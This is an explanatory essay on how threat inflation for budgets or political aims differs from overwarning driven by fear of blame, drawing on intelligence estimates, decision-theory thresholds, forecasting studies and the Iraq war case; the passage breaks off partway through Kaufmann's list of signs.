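# Threat inflation for money or politics, and overwarning from fear of blame

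## What separates threat inflation from warning too much out of fear of blame?

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger or more urgent than the evidence supports, usually to gain money, power or support for a policy. Political scientists have studied it mostly in American foreign policy, from estimates of Soviet strength during the Cold War to the case for invading Iraq in 2003. Officials will also warn too much out of fear of blame, if they expect one missed attack to end their career and several false alarms to do it little harm. People who hear the warning can find it hard to tell which motive is behind it.

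Suppose two officials in a country's navy read the same reports about a hostile neighbour. On any fair reading, there is about a one in twenty chance that the neighbour will mine the main harbour within a year, but both officials send the minister identical memos saying that mining is likely. One is a fleet planner who wants money for minesweepers and knows the minister won't fund them for a risk that small. The other is a watch officer who doesn't need minesweepers but remembers a predecessor who lost the post after an attack that nobody had warned of. The watch officer only needs to have sent the warning, while the planner also needs the minister to believe it and pay for the ships.

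The usual definition of threat inflation does not distinguish it from warning too much out of fear of blame. In *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, Thrall and Cramer (2009) describe threat inflation as an effort by elites to stir up concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". This standard depends on how someone with nothing to gain or lose would read the same evidence. Thrall and Cramer concede that several contributors to their book find the wording imperfect, and an obvious weakness is that such a reader seldom exists while the argument is going on. Realist scholars, who explain foreign policy by states' search for security, add that when a warning is given, usually nobody can say which estimates are implausible.

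In a chapter for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank critical of American military activism, Benjamin Friedman defines threat inflation by its effect, regardless of intention, as "speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger". It need not involve lying. In Friedman's example, a skier on a gentle slope in New Hampshire hears a warning about avalanches, with true stories of people buried in the Canadian Rockies. Everything the speaker says is accurate, but the speaker leaves out how unlikely an avalanche is in New Hampshire.

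The planner and the watch officer are both inflating the threat under Friedman's definition, so more precise terms help to tell them apart. Overwarning is warning more often, or more strongly, than the evidence and the public's own stakes justify, whatever the motive. Threat inflation in the narrow sense is overwarning for gain. Blame-driven overwarning comes from expecting more punishment for missing a danger than for raising a false alarm.

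### Misses, false alarms and worst cases

A miss is a real danger that nobody warned of, and a false alarm is a warning of a danger that does not come. *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) applies signal detection theory to intelligence work. In this theory, both mistakes depend on a person's skill at telling a real signal from noise and, separately, on their warning threshold, the probability of danger above which they decide to warn. More skill can reduce misses and false alarms together, while a lower threshold alone reduces misses but increases false alarms. The watch officer warns too much because fear of blame has lowered the threshold, not because of poor skill.

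In KCSI's *Born to warn*, Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School argue that false alarms, like missed threats, can do serious harm. Israeli services missed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, although they had collected evidence of the preparations. American warnings about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction were a false alarm, and the war that followed killed hundreds of thousands of people.

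A worst-case estimate describes the most an adversary could plausibly do, not what it will probably do. Such estimates have a proper use in planning, but they mislead readers who aren't told how unlikely the worst case is. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes two parallel series of papers that American agencies wrote between 1946 and 1952, one on whether the Soviet Union intended to start a war and the other on what attack it could mount. The capability papers used worst-case assumptions, usually for a date eighteen months to two years ahead, and did not discuss how likely war was. As time passed, the date of danger kept moving later, so it remained just as far away.

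### National Intelligence Estimates and how agencies dissent

Much of the evidence about American warnings comes from National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which set out the US intelligence agencies' agreed judgments on a question. The agencies have produced them in roughly their present form since 1950. The U.S. Code's *National Intelligence Council* section now assigns them to a council of senior analysts and outside experts, who write them for the Director of National Intelligence and must include the "alternative views" of agencies that disagree.

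Agencies negotiate the text of a National Intelligence Estimate. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, a senior official, a committee chair in Congress or a military commander asks for an estimate, or the National Intelligence Council starts one itself. The council sets the questions and a drafter writes a text. Experts from as many as seventeen agencies and departments comment on the draft and meet to argue over it, and then a board of senior representatives approves it. The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons took less than three weeks, while the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme took seventeen months. The council also depends on agencies to lend it staff, and Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* reported in November 2026 that the CIA was reluctant to do so.

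An agency that cannot accept the majority's judgment "takes a footnote", meaning that it records a dissent, which other agencies may join. According to the Los Angeles Times (2005), colleagues regard the practice as bad manners, so the printed dissents probably understate the real disagreement. Dissents are still fairly common, according to CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, partly because the failures over 11 September and Iraq persuaded officials to encourage them.

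Footnotes in intelligence estimates bear on motive because they show how agencies with different missions and budgets read the same evidence. In 1951, the agreed estimate was guarded about the risk of general war, but the Director of Naval Intelligence dissented, saying flatly that the Soviet Union was unlikely to choose general war in 1952. In the 2002 Iraq estimate, the State Department's intelligence bureau said there was not enough evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The Air Force's intelligence director thought it unlikely that Iraq was building its unmanned aircraft to deliver biological agents. All three dissenters rated the danger lower than their colleagues did, and the two on Iraq were right.

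### Five explanations for a warning that looks exaggerated

Critics first look to self-interest to explain threat inflation. Thrall and Cramer list institutional, electoral, bureaucratic, personal and material incentives to promote a threat. The standard examples are the missile gap and Team B, though both are more disputed than their reputation suggests. In 1960, John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap, a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles. In 1976, Team B, a panel of outside experts, judged Soviet aims to be more threatening than the CIA had.

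Fear of blame works through punishment instead of reward. Grønning and Stenslie name the heads of Israeli and French military intelligence and of the US Secret Service among those who lost their posts after recent misses. Their list includes no false alarms, so it cannot prove that misses are punished more than false alarms. According to the CIA's *Strategic Warning* paper, analysts risk blame for failing to warn if they are too cautious and accusations of "crying wolf" if they are too aggressive. Fear can also silence people. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) describes a campaign of firings and clearance revocations from which American intelligence officers are learning to say nothing. Fear of blame produces overwarning only where the person deciding whether to speak would suffer more for a miss than for a false alarm.

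Prudence on the country's behalf looks very similar from outside to overwarning from fear of blame. A one-in-twenty chance of losing the main harbour may well justify buying minesweepers, and an official who says so is not overwarning, provided the memo gives the odds. Unlike the watch officer, this official is weighing the country's losses rather than personal ones. Garthoff describes American estimators who leaned towards the worst plausible case because they thought an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean too much insurance. Strictly, this was a choice for policymakers, but nobody ever put it to them directly. Garthoff also doubts the reasoning, because it treated Soviet forces as fixed when they depended partly on what the United States built in response to its own estimates. If a rival arms in reply, the extra weapons increase the danger they were meant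 to guard against.

People can also overstate a threat by honest mistake. Psychologists have found that people attribute a rival's arms purchases to its hostile character and their own to circumstances, and that they interpret new facts to fit what they already believe. The Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that intelligence analysts had assumed Iraq's weapons existed and had treated ambiguous evidence as proof. Critics accuse the Bush administration of deliberately misleading people about the same war. Both accounts can be true, because the analysts who wrote the estimate of Iraq's weapons did not make the administration's speeches.

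Errors of this kind can still vary by institution. In 2025 most American agencies judged that Venezuela's government was not directing the gang Tren de Aragua's operations in the United States. The FBI dissented in part, judging that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate and used them as proxies. It relied on interviews with detained migrants, which the other agencies discounted because the migrants had reasons to say incriminating things. CSIS suggests that agencies overvalue the intelligence they collect themselves, which is probably enough to explain the disagreement.

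The remaining possibility is that the warning was sound and the danger did not arrive. Smith, a senior CIA estimator in the 1950s and 1960s, explains in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that "probable" in an NIE meant a chance of about 60 or 65 percent. Even if estimators used the word perfectly, nearly four in ten of the events they called probable would not happen. Smith complains that senior readers ignored this and called each such case a plain mistake.

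A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. A neighbour who sees minesweepers at work may decide not to lay mines, and the minister will then wonder why the country paid for the minesweepers. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, adds that a warning can reduce the harm without averting the crisis, and argues for judging warnings by how much they help instead of sorting them into successes and failures.

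This last explanation can also serve as an excuse, since anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can claim to have prevented it. A record of past forecasts doesn't easily settle the matter either. Smith once tried to calculate what share of the judgments in National Intelligence Estimates had proved right, but gave up because there were at least 25,000 judgments, many were too easy to count for much, and a great number were impossible to check.

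Whether a warning is exaggerated therefore depends on the evidence available at the time. Even if the neighbour does mine the harbour, the planner's memo overstated the odds. An estimate from September 1962 shows how a better memo might read. Written a month before American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, it left the impression that Moscow would probably not put them there. Smith thinks its writers wanted to convey something closer to a warning that the move was unlikely, but that the stakes were so high that the government should prepare for it. This wording separates the probability from the stakes, and it would have been a fair warning even if no missiles had reached Cuba.

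### Mixed motives and sincere belief

Real people have more mixed motives than the planner and the watch officer. Another essay from the Cato Institute finds both motives in the same American security bureaucracy, whose members fight to keep their share of the budget and are also "intensely interested in avoiding blame if disaster strikes". The two motives reinforce each other, because an agency that would take the blame for a missed attack has an honest use for more money to prevent one. A frightening report helps the agency get money and avoid blame, and the official who writes it might never decide which motive came first.

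Sincere belief in a threat doesn't rule out self-interest. After five years of arguing for minesweepers, the planner may be quite certain that the threat from mines is real. Psychologists distinguish ordinary shortcuts in reasoning from motivated biases, in which people protect their self-image or justify what they have already done. Thrall and Cramer use motivated bias to explain how leaders who look self-serving can believe that they are acting for the nation. Friedman describes a slower process, in which new politicians grow up hearing exaggerated threats and repeat them, some because it is safe and some because they believe them.

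Asking what the official would have written if there had been no reward or punishment would therefore help the minister more than a lie detector would.

### Different errors, different cures

The motive affects which dangers people exaggerate and which they neglect. The planner will probably exaggerate the threat from mines and may keep quiet about a danger whose remedy would send money to the army. Friedman expects this of real agencies and suggests that the US Coast Guard might hesitate to promote the terrorist threat if counterterrorism took it away from patrolling harbours. The watch officer will probably warn of anything that could lead to an inquiry, including sabotage and storms, and lose interest in dangers that are another office's responsibility. Mixed motives will make both patterns harder to see.

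The remedies differ more sharply. Better intelligence and training against bias can reduce honest error, but they wouldn't change either memo, since both officials already know the odds. To check the planner's claim, the minister needs someone with a reason to challenge it, such as an army officer whose own budget would shrink. Friedman recommends much the same for Washington. He would bring new participants into the fight, because nobody will manage to keep interests out of it. A rival would help less with the watch officer, who isn't asking for anything. There the minister has to change the penalties, by judging each warning on the evidence available at the time and by counting false alarms as well as misses.

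A reform can be wasted if it is based on the wrong explanation for exaggerated threats. Friedman suspects that analysts too readily blame misperception, because that explanation makes their own expertise important and its remedies threaten no powerful organisation. The same suspicion applies to an institute that already favours military restraint, since it suits the institute to find that officials mislead the public on purpose. Some realists think that exaggeration can't be cured, and that better intelligence can only limit it.

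## Why would fear of blame make someone warn too often?

An official who fears blame will warn too often if a miss is worse, relative to a false alarm, for the official than for the country. A miss usually harms the country more than a false alarm does, so some leaning towards warning is sensible. A short calculation from decision theory shows how much.

### The warning threshold

Call the probability of an attack p, the cost of a miss M and the cost of a false alarm F. An official who stays silent loses M if the attack comes, so silence costs p × M on average. An official who warns loses F if no attack comes, so a warning costs (1 − p) × F on average. Warning is the cheaper choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

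p > F / (F + M)

The fraction on the right is the warning threshold. The formula assigns no loss to a correct warning, and M covers only the harm that a warning would have prevented. Since the threshold depends on the ratio of the losses from the two mistakes, doubling both losses doesn't change it.

Suppose that a false alarm at the harbour does the country 1 unit of harm, in closed docks and idle ships, and that a miss does 9. The country is then better off with a warning only when the chance of an attack is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. For the watch officer, a false alarm means some teasing from colleagues, which also counts as 1, but a miss means an inquiry and the end of a career, which counts as 99. The officer's threshold for warning is therefore 1/(1 + 99), or 1 percent. If the officer and the country agree that the chance of an attack is between 1 and 10 percent, the officer will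 warn even though the country would be better off without the warning.

Suppose the navy's watch officers face 1,000 situations over the years. In 900 of them the chance of an attack is 2 percent, in 80 it is 15 percent, and in 20 it is 60 percent. On average, these three groups will include 18, 12 and 12 attacks, or 42 in all.

| Policy | Warnings | Correct warnings | False alarms | Missed attacks | Cost to the country | Blame for the officers |
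|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 42 | 378 | 4,158 |
| Warn above 10 percent | 100 | 24 | 76 | 18 | 238 | 1,858 |
| Warn above 1 percent | 1,000 | 42 | 958 | 0 | 958 | 958 |

With a 10 percent threshold, the officers send 100 warnings and are right 24 times. With a 1 percent threshold, they warn every time and are right 42 times. They no longer miss any attacks, but each of the 18 extra attacks they catch comes with 49 extra false alarms. That is more than the 9 false alarms the country would accept to avoid a miss, but fewer than the 99 the officers would accept. The total harm to the country from misses and false alarms is four times as high as before, and higher than if the officers never warned at all, while the officers' expected blame falls by almost half.

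### Prudence and self-protection

Even with the threshold that is best for the country, 76 of the 100 warnings are false alarms, and a newspaper that counted them would accuse the officers of warning too often. Prudent and self-protective officers both warn in the 100 more dangerous situations. They act differently only in the other 900, where the chance of an attack is 2 percent.

A very low threshold can be prudent too. Before the invasion of Iraq, Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly held that even a 1 percent chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon was too much. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, by the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers, cites this as an extreme case of accepting false alarms to avoid a miss. A 1 percent threshold makes sense for a country only if a miss would do at least 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. A nuclear explosion in a city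 might well do that much more harm than some unnecessary border inspections, but it is much less clear that it would do that much more harm than an unnecessary war. A probability that justifies a warning may therefore be far too low to justify an invasion.

The formula also leaves out time. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) built a model in which the analyst can wait for more evidence, at the risk of leaving too little time to respond. They applied it to Pearl Harbor. The probabilities of the possible attacks were fairly low, but the consequences were so large that an analyst who reasoned this way might have told the commanders something useful. Their model describes prudence, because the analyst considers what the decision-maker wants and not how an inquiry might affect the analyst.

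An officer could also report a 2 percent chance of attack and leave the threshold to the minister, but fear of blame can then distort the number itself. Tetlock and Mellers describe the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence. Like Garthoff's worst-case estimators, an analyst who uses it treats an underestimate as the worse mistake, and may inflate the probability if nothing else will produce the right policy. A minister who doesn't know about the inflation will then add a second margin of safety, making the country's response too cautious.

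### Blame from both sides

The ratio of 99 to 1 is invented, and real analysts get blamed for false alarms too. *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis, 2002) explains why they find it hard to escape both complaints. Analysts who wait for firm evidence usually warn too late for anyone to act, but if they warn early without it, they may not persuade officials to take costly and unpopular countermeasures.

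Davis's own material suggests that complaints in the 1990s were mostly about missed or late warnings. He reviews five critiques of the CIA's warning work. One followed the failure to warn of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, and two followed India's unexpected nuclear tests in 1998. In a fourth, a commission chaired by Donald Rumsfeld accused analysts of often being years late in noticing dangerous weapons programmes. The fifth proposed changing the purpose of warning. None of the five started from a false alarm. Davis adds that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics kept a scorecard of successful warnings. An analyst who read these critiques would have learned far more about what happens after a miss than after a false alarm.

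This changed soon after Davis wrote in September 2002. Critics were already faulting the agencies for failing to piece together the evidence before 11 September, and within three years an official commission faulted them for inferring too much from the evidence on Iraq. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this treatment "accountability ping-pong". After a miss, an agency lowers its threshold for warning, which leads to false alarms and a reputation for crying wolf. It then raises the threshold to restore its reputation, which makes another miss more likely.

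Fear of blame can also make the harbour officers warn too little. Suppose that after an embarrassing false alarm, they expect 33 units of blame for another one and still expect 99 for a miss. Their threshold for warning rises from 1 percent to 25 percent. They used to warn all the time. Now, though no better at recognising an attack, they warn in only 20 situations, are right 12 times and miss 30 attacks.

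Tetlock and Mellers blame this cycle partly on hindsight. Once people know how something turned out, they exaggerate how predictable it was, and they judge a decision by its result instead of the reasoning behind it. These habits are as unfair to someone who raised a false alarm as to someone who missed an attack, so they don't explain why misses would attract more blame. If Tetlock and Mellers are right, we would expect overwarning mainly in the years after a miss. They argue from psychology and organisational research and don't measure the cycle itself, and they call their curves of how much accuracy the agencies lose "purely speculative".

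As a remedy, they suggest that agencies score forecasts openly and that managers state which mistakes they will tolerate. A manager might accept dozens of false alarms to avoid missing one rare catastrophe, but treat the two mistakes as equally bad for common events. In the formula, accepting 36 false alarms to avoid one miss gives a threshold just under 3 percent, and treating the mistakes equally gives 50 percent. An analyst who knew these figures would have less need to guess what the next inquiry's members might want.

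### Warnings too vague to be wrong

The watch officer can also avoid blame by writing that the navy "cannot rule out" mining in the coming year. The officer can point to that sentence as a warning if mines appear, and it is still true if they don't, so a false alarm brings little blame. If the wording cuts the blame for a false alarm from 1 to 0.1 and the blame for a miss stays at 99, the officer's threshold for warning falls from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. Vague wording therefore encourages more warnings as well as weaker ones. An inquiry may still blame the officer for a miss if it decides that so weak a warning doesn't count.

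Fear of blame also encourages people to agree with one another. Tetlock and Mellers compare analysts with mutual fund managers, who stay close to the consensus because "they can't fire all of us". Tetlock and Mellers suspect that agencies hide their records out of a similar fear, because a clear list of past forecasts gives critics more to attack.

Two studies suggest how common vague forecasts are. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) collected 2,315 forecasts by Canadian government analysts. About 16 percent used words such as "could" or "might", which were too imprecise to translate into a probability. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) studied American estimates from 1957 to 1966 of which countries wanted nuclear weapons. According to the online appendix, 54 of 253 assessments, about 21 percent, were too vague to test.

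Neither figure measures motive. An analyst who writes "might" is sometimes being honest about not knowing, and in Miller's data the vague share was if anything higher in the 1950s than in the 1960s. Most of the analysts in both studies committed themselves to something that could turn out wrong, which is more than a purely self-protective official would do.

### How real intelligence forecasts have scored

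If fear of being blamed for missing a threat led analysts to exaggerate, the events they forecast should happen less often than their probabilities imply. However, Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence agencies don't track their accuracy and therefore don't know what biases they have.

The Canadian forecasts are the best exception. For almost seven years, the 15 analysts in a division covering the Middle East and Africa attached probabilities to their forecasts for internal use. Outside experts determined the outcomes, and Mandel and Barnes scored the 1,514 forecasts that had a clear outcome and full data. In 94 percent of them, the analysts had put the probability on the correct side of 50 percent. Their average probability almost exactly matched the share of events that occurred, so they did not inflate probabilities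 overall.

The analysts' forecasts were mostly too cautious. They fitted events better when Mandel and Barnes changed every 75 percent to 90 percent and every 25 percent to 10 percent. The analysts were more underconfident on hard questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers, whereas people in experiments usually become overconfident when questions are hard. Mandel and Barnes think the difference comes from accountability, because the analysts had to defend each forecast to managers and other sceptical readers. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found good accuracy and underconfidence in a larger collection, though they could score only 2,013 of its 3,622 forecasts.

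Caution of this kind can produce too much warning or too little. An analyst who puts a 10 percent danger at 25 percent is overwarning, and one who puts a 90 percent danger at 75 percent is underwarning. Most possible attacks are unlikely, so timid forecasts would tend to exaggerate them. On the harder questions, the analysts were most timid below 50 percent, where they overestimated the chance of unlikely events. This is the best support in these data for overwarning from fear of blame, but it is modest. Mandel and Barnes did not score dangers separately from harmless events such as elections, and they had no comparison group of analysts who were not held accountable. In an article for Policy Options, Mandel writes that Barnes directed the division whose forecasts they were scoring.

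Accountability doesn't always have this effect. Tetlock and Mellers describe experiments in which it made people's probability estimates more accurate, and others in which it made people more defensive and more attached to losing projects. The result depends largely on whether people must answer for their reasoning or for the outcome, and on whether they already know what the boss thinks.

The American estimates Miller studied contain a much clearer run of false alarms. In 1957 and 1958, American intelligence agencies made 32 testable predictions that a country wanted nuclear weapons or soon would, and only 14 were right. Of the 51 such predictions they made from 1960 to 1966, 43 were right. In the 1950s they had repeatedly suspected Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany, and they judged all seven much better afterwards. Miller checked other possible causes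 of the improvement, such as new satellites, new staff and vaguer wording, and credits it to learning from early failures.

Fear of blame doesn't explain this change well, since nothing suggests that misses became less dangerous to an analyst's career around 1960. If anything, the agencies came under new pressure to warn in January 1961, when an official review criticised their failure to detect Israel's nuclear weapons programme in time. On Tetlock and Mellers's theory, a wave of false alarms should have followed. Wrong assessments of all kinds did rise, from 3 of 36 in the 1960 estimate to 6 of 32 in the 1961 one, but with numbers this small the rise may be due to chance, and accuracy stayed far above its 1950s level. The early false alarms look more like honest mistakes that the agencies then corrected.

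Honest mistakes can lean towards alarm even when nobody fears blame. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College (not the Benjamin Friedman of the Cato chapter), surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty countries for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). He asked them for the probability that various statements about world affairs were true, and collected 63,130 answers. Statements they called 90 percent likely were true less than 60 percent of the time. Most of the officials would have scored better by answering 50 percent to every question.

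Jeffrey Friedman tested whether officials are biased towards believing the statements they are shown. He asked some the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to 100 percent. Over 280 such questions they added up to 110 percent, so the officials rated the statement they saw about 5 points too likely. An official who hears "the neighbour will mine the harbour" may believe it a little too readily for the same reason.

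These officials took the survey as part of a course, and none of them would lose their job over a wrong answer. Jeffrey Friedman also found roughly the same overconfidence in 775 members of the public who took one of the surveys. The bias can therefore arise without fear of blame, and two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence was enough to reduce it. But because nobody in the survey faced blame, it can't show that blame is harmless. A bias of 5 points is also too small to explain why an official would call a one-in-twenty danger likely. The officials' overconfidence could also make them miss dangers, since statements they gave a 10 percent chance of being true were true almost a third of the time.

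### Defensive decisions in other fields

Managers outside intelligence have also reported protecting themselves at their employer's expense. In *C. Y. A*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration about defensive decisions, in which a manager knows which option is best for the organisation but chooses another for self-protection. On average, the managers said that 2.5 of their 10 most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. Four in five admitted to at least one, and 17 percent said that at least half were defensive.

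Managers more often reported such decisions in teams that responded to failure by looking for someone to blame. The survey relied on what people remembered and were willing to admit, and superiors passed the invitation down the hierarchy. Those with the most to hide may therefore not have disclosed it, and Artinger and colleagues think the true figure is probably higher. All three researchers have ties to Simply Rational, a company that advises organisations on decision-making and stands to gain if the problem is large.

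A later experiment comes closer to testing the cause. Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with uncertainty*, gave scenarios to 315 managers in a large organisation. The managers made more defensive decisions when the scenario had both a team where it was unsafe to admit mistakes and a leader who did not seem authentic. Either condition alone did not have the same effect. This is good evidence that people protect themselves when they feel exposed, but a defensive decision need not be a warning. For example, some managers hire consultants to approve a decision they have already made, so that they can blame the consultants if it goes wrong.

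Credit ratings are closer to the harbour example, because a low rating warns investors that a borrower may not repay. Many observers thought that generous ratings had helped to cause the 2008 financial crisis. Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which made rating agencies much more liable for their mistakes (Dimitrov, Tang and Palia, 2014, *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*). In the formula, this raised the agencies' own cost of a miss.

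Dimitrov and colleagues found that the agencies then gave corporate bonds lower ratings, issued more false warnings and made less informative downgrades. *Fed Regs Fail* (2015), an article in Reason, a libertarian magazine hostile to such regulation, gives figures for 2006 to 2012. After the law, the agencies rated bonds below investment grade 20 percent more often than before and issued false warnings nearly twice as often. Stock and bond prices fell only about half as much after a downgrade as they had before the law.

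This is what we would expect from a lower threshold, and it is the closest of these cases to a direct observation of blame-driven warning. But the crisis came in the middle of the period and could have made the agencies more cautious even without a new law. More false warnings might also be worth accepting for fewer misses, if the old ratings were too generous. We can't say the new threshold is too low without knowing how much each kind of mistake costs investors.

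The same law's heavier penalty for misses also did not make Standard & Poor's harsher on the bonds of American state governments. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) reports that the agency's ratings of these governments became higher and more stable after the law, with fewer downgrades and more upgrades. One possible reason is that American states hardly ever default, so the agency had little to fear from a generous rating.

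### When acting on a false alarm brings the blame

Some practitioners think the usual account of blame is backwards. In an essay for The Cipher Brief, a former officer of the US Defense Intelligence Agency argues that leaders face visible, personal consequences for acting on a warning that turns out wrong, but share the blame with colleagues, predecessors and the institution if they ignore one that turns out right. The essay's main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. American intelligence predicted it correctly and in public, yet governments imposed their most important sanctions only after Russian forces had crossed the border.

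The essay's other examples include 11 September, the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the collapse of the Afghan government in 2021. The danger arrived in all of them, so they can't show how often leaders ignore warnings that prove false, or how often they are right to do so. Still, the argument has support from other kinds of administration. Battini and Decarolis, in *Defensive Administration*, describe officials who avoid making decisions that would serve the public, for fear of personal losses.

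The argument is compatible with blame-driven overwarning, because analysts send warnings and leaders decide whether to act on them. Suppose the minister expects 9 units of blame for closing the harbour needlessly and 1 for failing to close it in time. The minister would then close it only if the chance of attack reached 90 percent, and in none of the 1,000 situations is it higher than 60 percent. The watch officers would warn every time, the minister would never close the harbour, and all of them would be acting sensibly to limit their own blame. The officials whom Grønning and Stenslie list as losing their posts after a miss fit this division, since they were heads of intelligence or protective services, not the political leaders above them.

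The division breaks down if the minister can blame a false alarm on the officer who sent the warning. The officer then sets a higher threshold for warning, and fear of blame leads to silence. The Cipher Brief essay asks senior leaders to defend subordinates who acted prudently on sound intelligence, even when the worst case never came. That would help a minister's deputy who is afraid to close the harbour, but it would not restrain a watch officer who already warns every time. In a small port, one harbour master may do both jobs, and whether that person warns too much or too little may depend on whether a false alarm or a failure to warn ended the last harbour master's career.

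## How do budgets and political aims lead officials to exaggerate a threat?

Everyone who would share the bill for the minesweepers has a reason to object to the fleet planner's exaggerated memo, but few people do. Benjamin Friedman explains why in *Alarums and Excursions*, his chapter for the Cato Institute.

### Who has a reason to check the threat?

Suppose the minesweepers cost 300 million dollars, split among ten million taxpayers at 30 dollars each. A taxpayer would have to spend weeks reading about mines and the neighbour's navy to find out whether the chance of mining is one in twenty or one in two, and would then have to persuade many others. Saving 30 dollars isn't worth that effort, so most won't bother. The shipyard hopes for a contract worth 300 million, so it can afford to spend a million on studies of the mine threat.

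Friedman takes this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson. Anyone who got the programme cancelled would save every other taxpayer 30 dollars too, so each taxpayer does best by leaving the work to others. The shipyard doesn't have this problem because it keeps what it wins. Small groups with a lot at stake therefore organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake, even when the large group loses more in total.

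In defence, the agencies paid to provide protection also hold most of the information about the danger. Few others can afford the satellites that show where a foreign country keeps its missiles, and governments keep much of what they learn secret. If the navy owns the only aircraft that photograph a neighbouring country's stores of naval mines, a taxpayer who spent weeks researching the threat would still end up reading the navy's reports.

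Friedman expects people to start checking officials' claims when they themselves have more to lose. Young Americans who were likely to be drafted for the Vietnam War learned more about it and more often opposed it. Since the draft ended, volunteers in the armed forces have borne the heaviest burden of American wars, and their professional norms discourage them from opposing a war in public.

Rival agencies could check threat claims instead, and sometimes they do. But each American military service has received about the same share of the defence budget every year since the Kennedy administration, so a service usually gains more by arguing for a larger total than by disputing the threat another service cites. Members of Congress often join the defence committees because they have a base or factory at home. A member who questions the threat used to justify a colleague's factory can expect that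 colleague to question the threat used to justify theirs.

The CIA has more reason to be accurate, because accuracy is its mission. Friedman still expects it to lean towards the military's view, partly to avoid political isolation and partly because it serves presidents who listen to the military. Defence companies mostly keep quiet about threats in public because their interest is too obvious. Instead, they pay for studies by analysts who look independent. None of this requires a plot. Les Aspin, a congressman who later became defence secretary, described a thousand and one separate decisions that have "the effect of a conspiracy without there ever being one".

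### Alarm as a way to win a stalled argument

The planner can also use alarm to bring new people into an argument. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider compared democratic politics to a street fight with a crowd looking on. The outcome depends on whether the crowd joins in, so the losing side has a reason to involve it and the winning side has a reason to keep it out. If the finance ministry blocks funding for the minesweepers, the planner might leak the memo to a newspaper. The ministry would then have to justify its decision to frightened ferry passengers.

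The political scientist Theodore Lowi thought that American government especially encourages officials to exaggerate threats. It divides power among branches, committees and agencies, any of which may be able to stop a proposal, and a sense of crisis can overcome all of them at once. Freedman (2004), in *War in Iraq*, places the arguments for the Iraq war in a "long tradition of overstatement" by leaders who need the public to make sacrifices. He begins with Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who reportedly told President Truman in 1947 that he would have to frighten the country to get Congress to pay for aid to Greece and Turkey.

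Friedman adds that alarm rarely works. Officials who fail to rouse the public tend to make their warnings more alarming. Officials also use alarm to protect what they already have. For example, a navy with twenty minesweepers may talk about mines more often after a neighbouring country has scrapped half its mines.

### Which threats will officials exaggerate?

One of the three predictions Friedman draws from this account is more exaggeration about national security than about most other subjects, because ordinary people find it so hard to learn about foreign dangers.

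He also expects the response to a threat to depend on who gains from the response and who pays for it. The examples in the table apply his reasoning to the harbour.

| Response to the mine threat | Who gains | Who pays | What Friedman would expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy minesweepers | The navy and a shipyard, a lot | All taxpayers, a little | Alarm and heavy spending |
| Ban sailing at night | Everyone, a little | Ferry companies, a lot | Little or no action |
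| Move cargo to another port | The other port, a lot | The main harbour, a lot | A public dispute and a more balanced response |
| Print leaflets on how to spot a mine | Everyone, a little | Everyone, a little | Indifference |

The danger is the same size in every row. On this theory, a country can overreact to a threat while neglecting the cheapest remedy for it.

Friedman also predicts that fears will outlast dangers. The ships, careers and contracts created in response to a threat remain after it has gone, and the people who depend on them will look for a similar threat to replace it. Agencies prefer threats that suit what they already do. He expects this tendency to be strongest in large organisations with a single sense of mission, such as the US Air Force, which gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s.

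The theory is easier to illustrate than to test. Friedman says agencies exaggerate to win new programmes and may exaggerate even more when a threat fades, so he could explain a rise in alarm whether the danger was growing or shrinking. A firmer test would use the rows of the table where he expects silence, and check whether officials neglect serious dangers when a few powerful people would have to pay for the remedy. He gives examples of such neglect but no systematic comparison.

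### The case for war against Iraq

Political aims can also lead officials to exaggerate a threat. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, by Kaufmann (2004), is the most detailed account of how the Bush administration argued for invading Iraq. According to Kaufmann, senior officials had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein since early 2001, so they had chosen the policy more than a year before they began a public campaign for war in the summer of 2002.

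Kaufmann separates threat inflation from ordinary caution by four signs, any one of which is enough:

- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible
- worst-case claims on a whole series of questions that have little to do with one another
- a lower standard of proof for alarming evidence than for reassuring evidence
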